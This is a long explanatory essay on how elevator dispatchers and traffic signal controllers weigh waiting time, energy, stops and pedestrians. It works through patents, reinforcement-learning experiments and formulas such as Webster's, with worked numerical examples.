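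When saving energy makes passengers wait longer, someone has to decide how much longer is acceptable. Bittar made that choice himself in 1979, when he set a penalty of 20 seconds for starting a motor-generator. Hitachi's engineers made the trade-off adjustable. Kuzunuki, Morita and colleagues, in *Group-control method and apparatus for an elevator system with plural cages*, trace the idea to two Japanese patent applications published in 1983, which added a term for stops to an objective function based on waiting time. This term makes the controller favor a car that already has many stops to make near the new call. Giving it more weight saves energy but lengthens waits.

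### Two callers and two idle cars

Suppose one person on floor 6 and another on floor 12 both want to go down to the lobby on floor 1. Car A is idle on floor 5, and car B is idle on floor 13. A car takes 2 seconds to pass a floor and 8 seconds to stop. This example uses the number of starts as a rough measure of energy use.

| Plan | Wait on floor 6 | Wait on floor 12 | Average wait | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
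| A goes to 6, B goes to 12 | 2 s | 2 s | 2 s | 4 |
| B collects both | 22 s | 2 s | 12 s | 3 |
| A goes to 12, B goes to 6 | 14 s | 14 s | 14 s | 4 |
| A collects both | 34 s | 14 s | 24 s | 3 |

Nobody who cared only about average waits and starts would choose either of the bottom two plans. Sending each car to its farther caller takes as many starts as sending each to its nearer caller, and the waits are longer. Sending car A for both callers takes as many starts as sending car B for both, and doubles the average wait. The top two plans form the *Pareto front*, the set of options that can't be improved on one goal without getting worse on another.

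The plans on the front can be found by calculation, but choosing between them depends on how the owner weighs starts against waiting. If the owner counts each start as k seconds of average waiting, the first plan scores 2 + 4k and the second 12 + 3k, so the controller sends car B alone if k is more than 10. The caller on floor 6 then waits 20 seconds longer, and the other caller has an extra stop on the way down.

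A plan on the front can still be unacceptable, because the front reflects only the goals that engineers have written down. The comparison here, for example, covers only average waits and starts, so it leaves out the extra stop.

### Hitachi asks for targets

By the late 1980s, Hitachi's engineers thought controllers needed goals beyond waiting time and energy. Morita, Tobita and colleagues wrote in *Method and system of controlling elevators* that controllers designed around those two goals could keep the average wait down and still cause complaints to the owner or caretaker. The complaints were about long waits that recurred on the same floor at the same time of day, a distant car answering a call while a nearby one stood idle, and a crowded car arriving for someone with a large cart.

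They listed 15 possible goals, including riding time, long waits, crowding, noise and the number of starts, and proposed that the owner or caretaker set targets for at least two. The procedure has five steps:

1. The person at the keyboard describes the building and its traffic, then enters a target for each chosen goal, with a weight or a priority rank.
2. The system uses stored rules to select a few dispatching methods that might reach the targets. One candidate might minimise waiting time and another the longest wait.
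3. It simulates each method with the building's own traffic.
4. It selects the method whose predicted results fit the targets best, and displays both on a chart, with a solid line for the targets and a dashed line for the predictions.
5. The person accepts the method or changes the targets and weights and tries again. The controller stores an accepted method for use at a particular time of day.

The fourth step depends on how "fit" is measured. Suppose the target wait is 20 seconds, and one method is predicted to give 15 seconds and another 24. If the system measures plain distance from the target, the slower method fits better, because it misses by 4 seconds and the faster one by 5. Morita and colleagues recognised this problem and gave each goal separate weights for overshooting and undershooting, so that a wait below the target or a carrying capacity above it would carry no penalty. Otis's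 1993 formula, filed several years later, penalised waits shorter than 20 seconds.

Many caretakers would not know whether to ask for a waiting time of 20 seconds or 40. Hitachi's engineers therefore let them rate wishes such as "I like to take an uncrowded cage" from 1 to 5. The system converts each rating into a numerical target, such as a 40-second limit on waiting time, using curves based on a questionnaire and adjusted for the type of building. The caretaker can also compare goals two at a time, and the system calculates a weight for each goal from the answers.

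The chart shows the caretaker when the chosen method is likely to miss a target, but not why. The targets may be impossible to meet together, or a better method may exist outside the few the system simulated. Morita and colleagues accepted that the chosen method might not be on the Pareto front and considered it good enough in practice. Kuzunuki and colleagues added data from the real elevators to the display, so an operator can check the simulation as well as the targets. An owner choosing the four weights in Otis's formula would have needed a similar display to see what the weights did.

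### A target that sets the weight

Engineers at the Finnish manufacturer Kone extended the idea of a target. In *Method for controlling an elevator group*, Tyni and Ylinen (2005) argued that a designer who fixes the weights in advance may not choose what the owner needs, and that a compromise meant for most buildings will not be best for any one of them. Letting the building's staff set weights for every kind of traffic was unreasonably complicated. Energy made the choice harder because it is measured in a different unit. *Method for solving a multi-goal problem* explains that waiting and riding are fairly easy to compare when both are in seconds, but that goals in different units are difficult to balance in one formula.

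In Tyni and Ylinen's method, the owner chooses an average wait, such as 20 seconds, and the controller finds the weight that produces it. For each possible set of routes, the controller calculates

cost = (1 − w) × T + w × E

T is the total waiting time and E is the energy use, each measured in standard deviations from the average of a random sample of possible routes. The weight w runs from 0, where only waiting counts, to 1, where only energy does.

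Suppose the sampled routes have an average total wait of 100 seconds with a standard deviation of 20, and an average energy use of 50 units with a standard deviation of 10. One set of routes has a total wait of 80 seconds and uses 60 units, so T is −1 and E is 1. Another has a total wait of 110 seconds and uses 40 units, so T is 0.5 and E is −1. The controller chooses the quicker routes if w is below about 0.43 and the lower-energy ones if w is higher.

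A feedback controller then adjusts w by comparing the registration times of hall calls with the 20-second target. If the times have been shorter, it raises w, and the group saves more energy. If they have been longer, it lowers w. The adjustment has to be slow because single calls vary from zero to more than 90 seconds. In one example, w settled within about 40 calls, and the calls from then until the 180th averaged 20 seconds.

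Tyni and Ylinen justify the longer waits by pointing out that designers size an elevator group for the busiest times, so it has spare capacity for most of the day. An ordinary controller uses that capacity to answer calls very quickly, while theirs uses it to save electricity and would let the average wait rise from, say, 8 seconds to 20 on a quiet afternoon. When the building is so busy that even w = 0 cannot keep the wait down to 20 seconds, the controller misses the target.

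The target also applies only to the average wait, so the feedback controller makes no correction if half the callers wait 5 seconds and half wait 35. The people waiting 35 seconds could all be on one floor, which was one of the complaints Hitachi's engineers had tried to address.

### How much energy the method saves

Tyni and Ylinen reported an energy saving of 30–40% with a 20-second target. Their graphs cover traffic leaving the building, and the saving was largest when demand was below about 60% of capacity. A full working day also includes the morning rush, when less energy can be saved.

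Glad, Kokkala and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Energy Consumption by an Optimization Algorithm in Elevator Group Control*, simulated whole days in two hypothetical elevator groups, with traffic based on measurements from one office building with several tenants and another with a single tenant. They added a target for riding time, which Tyni and Ylinen's formula lacks. The controller minimises a weighted sum of waiting time, riding time and energy use, and two feedback controllers produce signals between 0 and 1. The signal q rises when the average wait is above its target. The signal r rises when stops and other delays add more than the target to the average ride. The weights are:

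- waiting: r + (1 − r) × q
- riding: r
- energy: (1 − r) × (1 − q)

If r is 1, waiting and riding count equally and energy is ignored, which helps the group carry as many people as possible. If r is 0 and q is 1, only waiting counts. If both are 0, only energy counts until one of the averages rises above its target. With r at 0.2 and q at 0.5, the weights are 0.6 for waiting, 0.2 for riding and 0.4 for energy.

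Glad and colleagues set the targets at 25 seconds for the wait and 20 seconds for the delay during the ride. With ordinary destination dispatch, the new method reduced the energy used to run the cars by 9% and the number of trips by 5%. The average wait rose by 11% and the average journey by 6%. Most of the saving came when people were leaving the building, around 11 a.m. and after 2 p.m.

Two other comparisons gave larger savings, but each changed more than the objective. Running energy fell by 11% when the controller could also delay its choice of car for passengers on the upper floors. Waits and journeys were shorter than in the version that had to choose at once, so some of the benefit came from this flexibility. In a conventional system, running energy fell by 17%, but the older system in that comparison used a simpler dispatching method, so some of the saving may come from better dispatching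 in general. The main drawbacks for passengers were fuller cars and more stops on the way.

The percentages also leave out the electricity elevators use while standing still, so the percentage saved on the whole elevator bill would be smaller. Glad and colleagues ran each simulation with three random sets of passengers and did not test the method in a real building.

An owner might want to reduce more than energy use. Hyokyung Bahn, a computer scientist in Seoul, designed a scheduling method for buildings where the price of electricity changes during the day. The method aims to minimise the bill without making passengers wait longer, which could mean using more energy when electricity is cheap. *Solution for an Elevator Call Allocation of an Elevator Group* (2024), a US patent application, adds a penalty for bending the ropes.

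### One number for the building manager

*Elevator Call Allocation with Adaptive Multi-Objective Optimization*, a US patent application published in July 2025, describes several ways to change the objective as traffic changes. Its energy-saving version uses essentially the same weights as Glad and colleagues, so it probably also comes from Kone.

In a simpler version, the controller combines waiting time and journey time, and calculates the weight on waiting from the current average wait. With the example settings, that weight falls from about 0.74 when the average wait is 20 seconds to about 0.01 when it is 60. This looks backwards, since waiting seems to matter least when waits are longest. But journey time includes the wait, so if the weight is a, the cost is

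a × wait + (1 − a) × (wait + ride) = wait + (1 − a) × ride

A second of waiting always counts as 1, while a second of riding counts as about 0.26 when the average wait is 20 seconds and 0.99 when it is 60. Smith and Peters's 2012 formula likewise gives riding more weight as traffic increases.

Another version gives building managers a single setting, a target for the ride. It can apply to the ride itself or to the delay that stops add to it. The feedback controller adjusts the weights to meet this target, and the manager can choose among three kinds of service:

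| Target for the ride | What the controller minimises |
|---|---|
| Zero | Journey time at all hours |
| A small value, such as 20 s | Waiting time in light traffic, journey time in heavy traffic |
| A large value | Waiting time |

The application presents this as an easy way for managers to express their preferences, and it is easier than choosing weights for several kinds of traffic. But the number is a target only in the middle row. Elevators that share rides cannot reduce the delay to zero, so entering zero keeps the controller minimising journey time. A manager who enters 60 seconds because she does not mind long rides is in effect asking for short waits. In heavy traffic, the controller may override the manager's setting and maximise the number of people carried.

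### Weights, targets and ranks

In the example of the two idle cars, an owner who uses weights has to know whether saving a start is worth 10 seconds of average waiting. If she instead asks for an average wait of no more than 15 seconds and as few starts as possible, the controller sends car B for both callers. If she ranks waiting above energy and sets no targets, the controller sends both cars, and would do so even if the second car saved only a tenth of a second.

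Weights are the hardest of the three to choose, because their effect on waits depends on the building and the traffic. But once the owner has chosen a weight in fixed units, such as seconds per start, the controller will never make passengers wait longer than the energy saving is worth to her. A target can allow longer waits than that, because it sets the average wait without specifying how much extra waiting an energy saving justifies. To bring a quiet afternoon's average up to 20 seconds, Tyni and Ylinen's controller may add several seconds of waiting to save very little electricity.

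Targets are easier to discuss, however. A tenant can say whether a target of 20 seconds is acceptable, and the owner can check whether the elevators meet it. Tyni and Ylinen thought the target was simple enough for a building's staff to set, and that they could even use a calendar to set different targets for different days and hours. A limit can also be combined with another goal. The simulation program Elevate lets designers minimize waiting time, minimize journey time, or minimize journey time with a constraint on waiting, according to its help page *Destination control (ACA)*.

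Ranks require the least information, but an order of importance does not show how much of one goal to give up for another. Hitachi's system combined ranks with targets, so the controller could turn to the next goal once it had met the first target. Glad and colleagues use all three methods. The engineers ranked carrying capacity first, waiting second and energy last, the owner can choose the targets, and the feedback controllers calculate the weights.

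### Who waits and who pays

All these methods assume that someone can choose goals on behalf of everyone in the building. Morita and colleagues use the word "user" both for a passenger who wants to board now and for the person at the keyboard who accepts or rejects the predicted service. In their hotel example, the designer assumes that guests with luggage want an uncrowded car and accurate information about which one is coming. In their example of a single-company office, the settings favor carrying many people quickly, to make work more efficient. Both may be good guesses about what passengers want, but the office settings also reflect what an employer wants.

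Passengers bear the longer wait, while the owner usually receives the electricity bill. Suppose a building has 4,000 passenger trips a day, an average wait of 20 seconds, and moving cars that use 200 kWh a day. If Glad and colleagues' results for ordinary destination dispatch applied there, the average wait would rise by 2.2 seconds and daily energy use would fall by 18 kWh. At 20 cents per kWh, the owner would save $3.60 a day, and passengers would together wait almost two and a half hours longer, so accepting the trade would value their time at about $1.50 an hour.

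These are invented figures for one building, and 2.2 seconds may be too little for anyone to notice. Saving electricity can also benefit people outside the building, and Glad and colleagues give climate change as a reason for their work. But a controller that has only an average wait and an energy total never makes this comparison, and the owner has little reason to make it herself. In a building with many tenants, the owner could receive the whole saving while other firms' employees wait longer. A company that owns its offices pays for its employees' time as well as the electricity, so it has more reason to care about both.

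Passengers who dislike the result can complain, as they did to the owners whom Hitachi's engineers had in mind. Complaints work better for a three-minute wait than for a few extra seconds on every trip, which people may not notice or blame on traffic. An owner could ask passengers before setting the target. A questionnaire like the one behind Hitachi's curves would be a reasonable start if passengers were the ones answering it.

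The loss may not show up in the controller's data either, because a conventional system doesn't time individual passengers. According to the 2025 application, if the controller shortens rides by lengthening waits, the change "may not be visible to the user".

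## Dispatchers that learn: Massachusetts 1995 and Amsterdam 2025

Tyni and Ylinen's controller adjusts a weight while the elevators run, but engineers wrote the procedure that picks the routes. In *reinforcement learning*, engineers define how results are scored, and the controller learns how to act to improve its score. It starts almost at random, receives a score for the results, and gradually favors the actions that have led to better scores. It needs no examples of good dispatching, which helps because nobody knows the best way to run a group of elevators.

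Apart from any hard constraints, the score is then the controller's only information about what good service is. *Agents and Reinforcement Learning*, a 1997 magazine article that used elevators as its example, said that for many problems, "once preferences are known, we're almost done". But engineers still have to turn the preferences into numbers, and two simulated elevator groups, built thirty years apart, show how those numbers can mislead.

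### Four cars and 60,000 hours

In 1995, Crites and Barto of the University of Massachusetts published the first of these experiments, using their simulated afternoon rush in a ten-storey building with four cars. Each car had its own learning program, which decided only whether to stop at the next floor or pass it, and hard constraints determined the rest. Besides the usual rules about stopping at riders' floors and reversing direction, a car could not stop where nobody wanted to get on or off, or collect passengers from a floor where another car had already stopped.

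Before each decision, the program estimates the future penalty for both choices, based on passengers' squared waits, and usually takes the one with the lower estimate. It corrects its estimate at the next decision. Suppose it estimated a penalty of 50 for stopping. Over the next 10 seconds, waiting passengers add 8, and the better of the two choices then available has an estimated penalty of 45. Later penalties count for less, by about 10% for every 10 seconds, so the 45 counts as about 41. The total is 49, so the program slightly lowers its estimate for stopping in that situation. There are at least 10²² possible situations, too many to list, so a small neural network calculates the estimates and applies what it learned in one situation to similar ones.

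In *Elevator Group Control Using Multiple Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Crites and Barto (1998) report that after 950 simulated hours of training, their dispatcher's average wait was 19.3 seconds, about the same as with simple rules. The average fell to 15.3 seconds after 7,500 hours and 14.7 seconds after 60,000 hours, or nearly seven years of elevator traffic. The longest run took four days on a workstation.

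A real controller cannot count the people waiting, so Crites and Barto tried two ways of scoring the program's decisions during training. The first used every passenger's wait, supplied by the simulator. The second used only the time since each button press, and estimated later arrivals from how soon somebody had pressed the button after the previous car. If that took 50 seconds, the program assumed one new passenger every 50 seconds. The average waits were almost equal, at 15.2 and 15.3 seconds, but the share of passengers waiting over a minute was 0.07% with the first method and 0.16% with the second. Only the scoring used the simulator's wait times, so a controller trained the first way could still run in a real building.

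The training penalty also rose more steeply than the square of the wait. Crites and Barto wanted to minimise the average squared wait and judged the finished controllers on it. But during training, the program added up the squares of everyone's waits so far at every moment, which comes to t³/3 for a passenger who waits t seconds. Adding up twice the wait so far would have given t². Later penalties counted for less, so the total rose less steeply than a cube. A 60-second wait was penalised about 20 times as heavily as a 20-second wait, compared with 27 times for a cube and nine times for a square. The mismatch probably did little harm, since both penalties push the controller to shorten long waits, but nobody would notice it without working through the equations.

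### The measure decides the winner

Crites and Barto compared their controllers with eight other methods over 30 simulated hours. The two strongest rivals search through possible assignments. *Finite intervisit minimisation* (FIM) tries to minimise squared waits, and *empty the system* (ESA) looks for the fastest way to clear the building if nobody else arrives. In one learned version the four cars shared a network, and in the other each car had its own. With down traffic only, the results were:

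| Method | Average wait | Average squared wait | Average journey | Waits over 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sectors | 21.4 s | 674 | 47.7 s | 1.12% |
| Load balancing | 19.4 s | 658 | 53.2 s | 2.74% |
| FIM | 16.0 s | 359 | 47.9 s | 0.11% |
| ESA | 15.1 s | 338 | 47.1 s | 0.25% |
| Learned, shared network | 14.8 s | 320 | 41.8 s | 0.09% |
| Learned, separate networks | 14.7 s | 313 | 41.7 s | 0.07% |

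The learned controllers came first on all four measures, but the order of the older methods depended on the measure. Load balancing narrowly beat the sector method on squared waits, so an engineer choosing between the two by Crites and Barto's objective would have picked the one with more long waits. ESA beat FIM on every measure except the share of waits over a minute.

Crites and Barto then added two passengers a minute travelling up from the lobby, without retraining the controllers:

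| Method | Average wait | Average squared wait | Average journey | Waits over 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sectors | 27.3 s | 1,252 | 54.8 s | 9.24% |
| Load balancing | 21.7 s | 826 | 54.4 s | 4.74% |
| ESA | 18.0 s | 524 | 50.0 s | 1.56% |
| FIM | 17.9 s | 476 | 48.9 s | 0.50% |
| Learned, shared network | 16.9 s | 476 | 42.7 s | 1.53% |
| Learned, separate networks | 16.9 s | 468 | 42.7 s | 1.40% |

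Load balancing now beats the sector method on every measure. The learned controllers still have the shortest average waits and journeys, but they leave about three times as many passengers waiting over a minute as FIM does. At the simulation's arrival rates, roughly 26,000 passengers would arrive in 30 hours. About 130 of them would wait more than a minute under FIM, compared with 370 to 400 under the learned controllers.

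FIM and the controller with the shared network have the same average squared wait, 476, which is the square of the average wait plus the variance. For FIM, this is 17.9², or 320, plus 156. For the learned controller, it is 16.9², or 286, plus 190. The two are equally good on the objective that Crites and Barto chose, but an owner whose tenants complained about rare long waits, as Otis's customers did, would choose FIM. Another owner might prefer the learned controller because it shortened the average journey by 6 seconds.

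When Crites and Barto doubled the up traffic, the learned controllers again came first on all four measures. About 2.4% of their passengers waited over a minute, compared with 3.1% for FIM. So a change in traffic can reverse a ranking even if the measure stays the same.

They considered the short journeys the most notable result because the training cost didn't include time in the car. That omission also means the cost wouldn't penalize long journeys in a different building.

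The gap between the two learned controllers is too small to mean much. A later report to the US Air Force, which helped fund the work, puts them in the opposite order. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Adaptive Neural Networks* (Barto, 1996) gives average waits of 14.4 seconds for the shared network and 14.9 for the separate ones.

### Was the gain worth the training?

Nikovski and Brand (2003), who proposed their own method in *Marginalizing Out Future Passengers in Group Elevator Control*, thought the approach was well founded in theory but "completely impractical for commercial systems". They objected that 60,000 hours of simulation had covered a single traffic pattern and shortened waits by only 2.65% compared with much faster methods. The 2.65% is the drop from 15.1 seconds under ESA to 14.7 seconds.

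Crites and Barto's comparison with ESA makes the gain look small, because ESA uses the number of people waiting on each floor, which a conventional controller doesn't know. A version of ESA that estimates those numbers had an average wait of 15.8 seconds, and the learned controller improved on it by 7%. Crites and Barto had set out to minimise squared waits rather than average wait, and the learned controller reduced squared waits by 13% against the same version of ESA. It also reduced journey times by 13%.

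The objection about the amount of computation has weakened as computers have become cheaper. Most of that computation also happens before installation, whereas FIM and ESA need so much calculation at every decision that Crites and Barto doubted they could run in real time. But Nikovski and Brand were right that one traffic pattern isn't enough. Crites and Barto wrote that a controller for a real building would also have to train on the morning rush and on traffic between floors, control the doors, and park idle cars.

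### Points for boarding and arriving

Later researchers had far more powerful learning methods, and Wan (2024) noted that Crites and Barto's simple network left room for improvement. Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet (2025), in *Novel RL Approach for Efficient Elevator Group Control Systems*, applied newer methods to a model of the six-elevator, 15-floor system at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. They reconstructed passengers' trips from button presses recorded in June 2023 and estimated each group's size from patterns found in other buildings. When someone presses a hall button, the controller decides which car or cars to send and cannot change that decision later.

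Its score has several parts, which Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet balanced by hand. They charged the time penalties every tenth of a second, converted here to whole seconds:

| Event | Points | Equivalent in one passenger's time |
|---|---|---|
| A passenger waits or rides for a second | −0.1 | 1 s |
| A car moves for a second | −0.1 | 1 s |
| A passenger boards | +2 | 20 s |
| A passenger arrives | +2 | 20 s |
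| A car stops for a call but is full | −10 | 100 s |
| The controller sends no car (one version only) | −100 | 1,000 s |

The points for boarding and arriving are an example of *reward shaping*, in which engineers add points to speed up learning. At busy times, the controller may make many other decisions between sending a car and delivering the passenger, so it is hard to tell which decision led to the delivery. Boarding points give an earlier signal that sending the car was a good decision.

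If every passenger eventually arrives, each one earns four points whatever the controller does, so the extra points don't change which controller gets the highest total from the same passengers. They have a small effect during training, because rewards count for 5% less with each further decision. Delaying a boarding until after the next hall call makes its two points worth 0.1 less, which is the same reduction as for another second of one passenger's time.

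In other systems, a bonus can change the goal as well as the speed of learning. *Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues, 2025) includes a bonus for carrying passengers in a simpler test, where a single elevator takes people to the ground floor. If the queue on a floor is full, newcomers take the stairs, and the penalty for waiting doesn't include them. Without the bonus, the controller would lose nothing when people took the stairs.

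### A second car for the same call

In the Amsterdam simulation, the learned controller saved about 2 seconds per passenger, or roughly 10%, compared with ETD, ThyssenKrupp's rule for minimising journey time and delays to others. The learned controller also used more energy.

Much of the saving came from sending more than one car to a call, which ETD doesn't do. When Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet limited the learned controller to one car, it did only slightly better than ETD and used a similar amount of energy. Allowing two cars reduced passengers' time further but increased energy use. Allowing three saved no more time and used still more energy. The three-car controller could still have sent only one or two cars, but it had 41 possible choices instead of 21, which probably made training harder.

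The weights help explain why the controller sent extra cars. Moving a second car for 20 seconds incurs a 2-point penalty, so sending it improves the score if it saves passengers more than 20 seconds in total. It may also prevent the 10-point penalty when a large group is waiting and the first car is nearly full. An owner who pays for the electricity might give a second of car movement more weight than a second of one passenger's time.

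These results don't show how much of the 10% came from learning, because a rule-based controller that could send two cars might have done as well. The learned controller also received every car's ETD score as an input, so it could build on the method it was compared with.

Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet point out that changing the weights would shift the balance towards saving energy, but the controller would then have to be trained again. Training took 10 million decisions in their experiments. With Tyni and Ylinen's method, an owner can enter a new waiting-time target while the elevators are running.

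Another version of the controller had six branches, each deciding whether to send one car. When none of them sent a car, the controller incurred a 100-point penalty, and these penalties made its total far worse than the first version's. But its average passenger time was similar, so the two versions differed far less in service than in their totals.

### A higher score with longer waits

To test the controller in a busier building, Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet made the groups at each hall call 1.5 times and then twice as large, without retraining it. Passengers still waited less than they did with ETD. The controller also sent fewer cars to each call, which left more cars free for the next one.

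But when the groups were 1.5 times as large, the total reward rose for both controllers even though passengers waited longer. Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet explain that more passengers brought more points for boarding and arriving.

A short calculation shows how this happens. If one leaves out car movement and full cars, a passenger whose journey takes T seconds adds 4 − 0.1T points to the total. A 20-second journey adds 2 points, a 40-second journey adds none, and a longer one reduces the total. Here are three invented buildings:

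| Passengers | Average journey | Points per passenger | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 s | 2.0 | 2,000 |
| 1,500 | 25 s | 1.5 | 2,250 |
| 2,000 | 32 s | 0.8 | 1,600 |

The second building has the highest total, although its average journey is 25% longer than the first building's. In the third building, the extra passengers no longer make up for the longer journeys.

Removing the bonuses would not make the totals comparable, because they would still depend on how many people use the elevators as well as how well the elevators serve them. The first building would score −2,000, while a building with 1,500 passengers and the same 20-second journeys would score −3,000. Dividing each total by the number of passengers would put the building with the shortest average journey first, with or without the bonuses.

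The problem doesn't affect a comparison between two controllers that carry the same passengers. Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet compared their controller with ETD this way, and they also reported waiting times separately. But if the building filled up and waits grew longer, an owner who tracked the total from year to year could conclude that service was improving.

### Learned dispatchers in commercial use

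It is unclear whether any commercial building in 2026 uses a dispatcher trained by reinforcement learning. Crites and Barto tested theirs only in simulation. Vaartjes and Francois-Lavet did the same, and they say the university would need additional rules for fires and cars under maintenance before installing their system. Salaorni and colleagues write that reinforcement learning still has difficulty gaining adoption in many real applications.

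Manufacturers' descriptions don't settle the question. Crites and Barto complained in 1998 that companies wrote vague accounts of their methods for marketing, and did not want to help competitors. Hitachi's *Group Control Elevator System* describes a product called FIBEE that learns from daily usage data and sends cars to the busiest floors at times such as the morning rush. Hitachi says it aims to shorten waits, but it gives no training objective, and the software may learn only to predict demand. TK Elevator's *AGILE* describes software that gauges traffic and groups passengers by destination, but does not mention learning.

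Otis also uses software to search for settings that improve a measured result, tuning hundreds of parameters on a virtual copy of a building. But the software adjusts a dispatching method that engineers have already written.

A manufacturer could also start with its existing controller and let it learn from there. Crites and Barto describe a 1994 design by Markon and colleagues, who trained a neural network to imitate a controller made by Fujitec, then kept changes to the network that improved its performance on a sample of traffic. In simulation, this shortened the average wait by about one second in a typical building and almost four in an unusual one. The network would provide adequate service from the first day, but Crites and Barto suspected it might never move far enough from the old controller to find a much better method.

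## Road traffic signals: vehicle delay, stops, people and pedestrians

Traffic engineers were calculating delay by hand well before elevator controllers could estimate it by computer. In 1958, F. V. Webster of Britain's Road Research Laboratory published a formula for the length of a traffic signal's *cycle*, the time it takes to give every approach a green light and start again. He wanted to minimise average delay per vehicle. Engineers have since added stops, buses and pedestrians to that goal, and in 2013 California's legislature voted to stop treating car delay as environmental harm.

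### Webster's formula

The cycle with the least delay, in seconds, is approximately

cycle = (1.5L + 5) / (1 − Y)

L is the time lost in each cycle while the lights change and drivers get moving. Y measures how busy the intersection is. For each green phase, engineers take the busiest lane and divide the number of cars that arrive in an hour by the number that could pass if the light stayed green. Y is the sum of these ratios.

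Suppose two streets cross, and the busiest lane on each brings 630 cars an hour and could carry 1,800. The ratio of flow to capacity is 0.35 for each lane, so the sum, Y, is 0.7. If the signal loses 10 seconds per cycle, the best cycle length is (15 + 5) / 0.3, or about 67 seconds.

A University of Idaho guide explains why cycles can be too short or too long. In a short cycle, the lights change so often that lost time takes up much of the hour. In a long one, drivers wait longer for their turn. Webster's formula for average delay, in its simplified form, includes both effects:

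delay = 0.9 × [C(1 − g)² / (2(1 − gx)) + x² / (2q(1 − x))]

C is the cycle length, g is the share of the cycle that is green for the lane, q is the number of cars arriving per second, and x is the number of arrivals as a share of the most cars that can pass during the green time. The first term is the delay if cars arrived evenly, and it grows with the cycle length. The second term is the extra delay caused by random arrivals. It rises steeply as x approaches 1, which happens when a short cycle leaves too little green time.

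Neither formula includes pedestrians. If people can start crossing only during a 10-second walk signal in each cycle, someone who arrives at a random moment waits (C − 10)² / 2C seconds on average. At the example intersection, the results are:

| Cycle | Average delay per car | Average pedestrian wait | Longest pedestrian wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 s | 44.4 s | 11.3 s | 30 s |
| 50 s | 28.2 s | 16.0 s | 40 s |
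| 67 s | 25.1 s | 24.2 s | 57 s |
| 100 s | 27.9 s | 40.5 s | 90 s |
| 120 s | 30.7 s | 50.4 s | 110 s |

A 100-second signal cycle saves each driver only 0.3 seconds compared with a 50-second cycle, but it makes pedestrians wait 24.5 seconds longer on average. An engineer who counted only cars would choose the 100-second cycle.

Busy intersections need longer cycles because the lost time then takes up a smaller share of the hour. Ten lost seconds are a fifth of a 50-second cycle but a twelfth of a 120-second one. If Y rises to 0.85, Webster's formula gives a cycle of 133 seconds. Neighbouring signals usually need the same cycle length so that cars can meet a series of green lights. Pedestrians at a quiet intersection may therefore wait longer because of traffic at a busy one nearby.

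### Adding stops: TRANSYT and SCOOT

Webster's formula times one intersection at a time. Robertson (1969), in *TRANSYT*, introduced a computer program that coordinates signals across a network. It searches for the timings with the lowest *performance index*, a weighted sum of delay and stops:

index = D + kS

D is the total delay in vehicle-seconds, S is the number of times vehicles stop, and k is the number of seconds of delay that count as much as one stop. One timing might make 20 cars stop for 10 seconds each, so D is 200 and S is 20. Another might make 10 cars stop for 25 seconds each, so D is 250 and S is 10. The program chooses the second timing if k is more than 5.

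Stopping and accelerating burn fuel, so an engineer can choose k to minimise fuel use instead of time. *Derivatives of the performance index for the traffic model from TRANSYT* (1995) already described a weighted combination of delays and stops as "conventional". TRANSYT is still on sale, and TRL Software describes the program's index as an economic cost, which puts both delays and stops in money.

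TRANSYT calculates fixed plans from average traffic, and these go out of date. In the 1970s, Robertson and others at the same British laboratory, by then the Transport and Road Research Laboratory, developed a system that adjusts the signals as traffic changes. *SCOOT* (Hunt, Robertson and colleagues, 1981) describes how wire loops under the road detect vehicles some distance before each signal, and a computer uses the data to predict the queue at the stop line. The basic performance index is the sum of the average queues. This also measures delay, since a queue that averages six cars for an hour adds up to six vehicle-hours of waiting. Engineers can add a weight for stops, and another for queues that reach back towards the previous intersection.

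SCOOT doesn't use that index for every decision, however:

- **When to change the lights.** A few seconds before each change, the computer compares making it earlier, on time or later. It picks the option that gives the busiest approach the lowest *degree of saturation*, which is x in Webster's delay formula.
- **How to coordinate neighbours.** Once per cycle, it considers shifting an intersection's whole schedule by a few seconds and chooses the shift with the lowest performance index on the adjoining streets.
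- **How long the cycle should be.** It lengthens or shortens the shared cycle to keep the busiest intersection at about 90% saturation.

The first rule protects the worst-off approach, much as Otis's 1993 formula was meant to protect the longest-waiting caller, while the second minimizes a total. The second can still favor some streets over others. When queues build up, SCOOT improves coordination on short streets by worsening it on longer ones, which have more room for waiting cars.

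Hunt and colleagues report that in tests at 62 signals in Glasgow and Coventry, SCOOT reduced vehicle delay by an average of about 12% compared with up-to-date fixed plans. Many cities were using old plans that would have been easier to beat. Researchers drove instrumented cars along set routes to measure journey times, so the results describe service to vehicles.

Pedestrians affect SCOOT mainly through hard constraints. The time they need to cross helps set the shortest permitted cycle, typically 30 or 40 seconds, and engineers cap the cycle at 90 to 120 seconds to avoid very long red lights. Within those limits, the index doesn't improve if a pedestrian crosses sooner. Pedestrians can still benefit from a rule that lets quieter intersections run two cycles in the time the busiest one runs one. Hunt and colleagues consider this particularly useful at pedestrian crossings.

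### Forty people on one bus

An index of vehicle delay counts a bus with 40 people on board the same as a car with one. Suppose 12 cars, each carrying only a driver, are approaching a green light on the main road while the bus waits on the side street. The controller can keep the light green for another 15 seconds so that all 12 cars get through, or change it now and make each car wait 25 seconds.

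| Choice | Extra delay | Vehicle-seconds | Person-seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the green | Bus waits 15 s | 15 | 600 |
| Change now | 12 cars wait 25 s each | 300 | 300 |

A controller that minimises vehicle delay extends the green, while one that minimises person delay changes the lights for the bus if it carries more than 20 people, assuming one person in each car. With an average of 1.5 people in each car, the threshold rises to 30.

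The controller therefore needs a count of the people on the bus. A loop in the road detects a vehicle but can't count its passengers, just as a hall button can't count the people on a landing. If engineers assume that every bus carries 40 people, the controller will stop the 12 cars for a late-night bus carrying five, even though stopping the cars causes 300 person-seconds of delay and holding the bus would cause only 75.

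### Surtrac in Pittsburgh

In June 2012, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University installed Surtrac, a traffic signal control system, at nine intersections in Pittsburgh's East Liberty neighborhood. Its objective is to minimize the total delay for all vehicles passing through an intersection (Smith, Barlow and colleagues, 2013, *SURTRAC*). Cameras detect approaching cars, and a computer at each signal groups them into clusters and searches for the order of clusters that gives the least total delay. The computer can revise its schedule every second, and it sends the expected departures to neighboring signals so they can plan for them. Engineers wrote this procedure, unlike the learned traffic controllers that researchers have tried in simulation.

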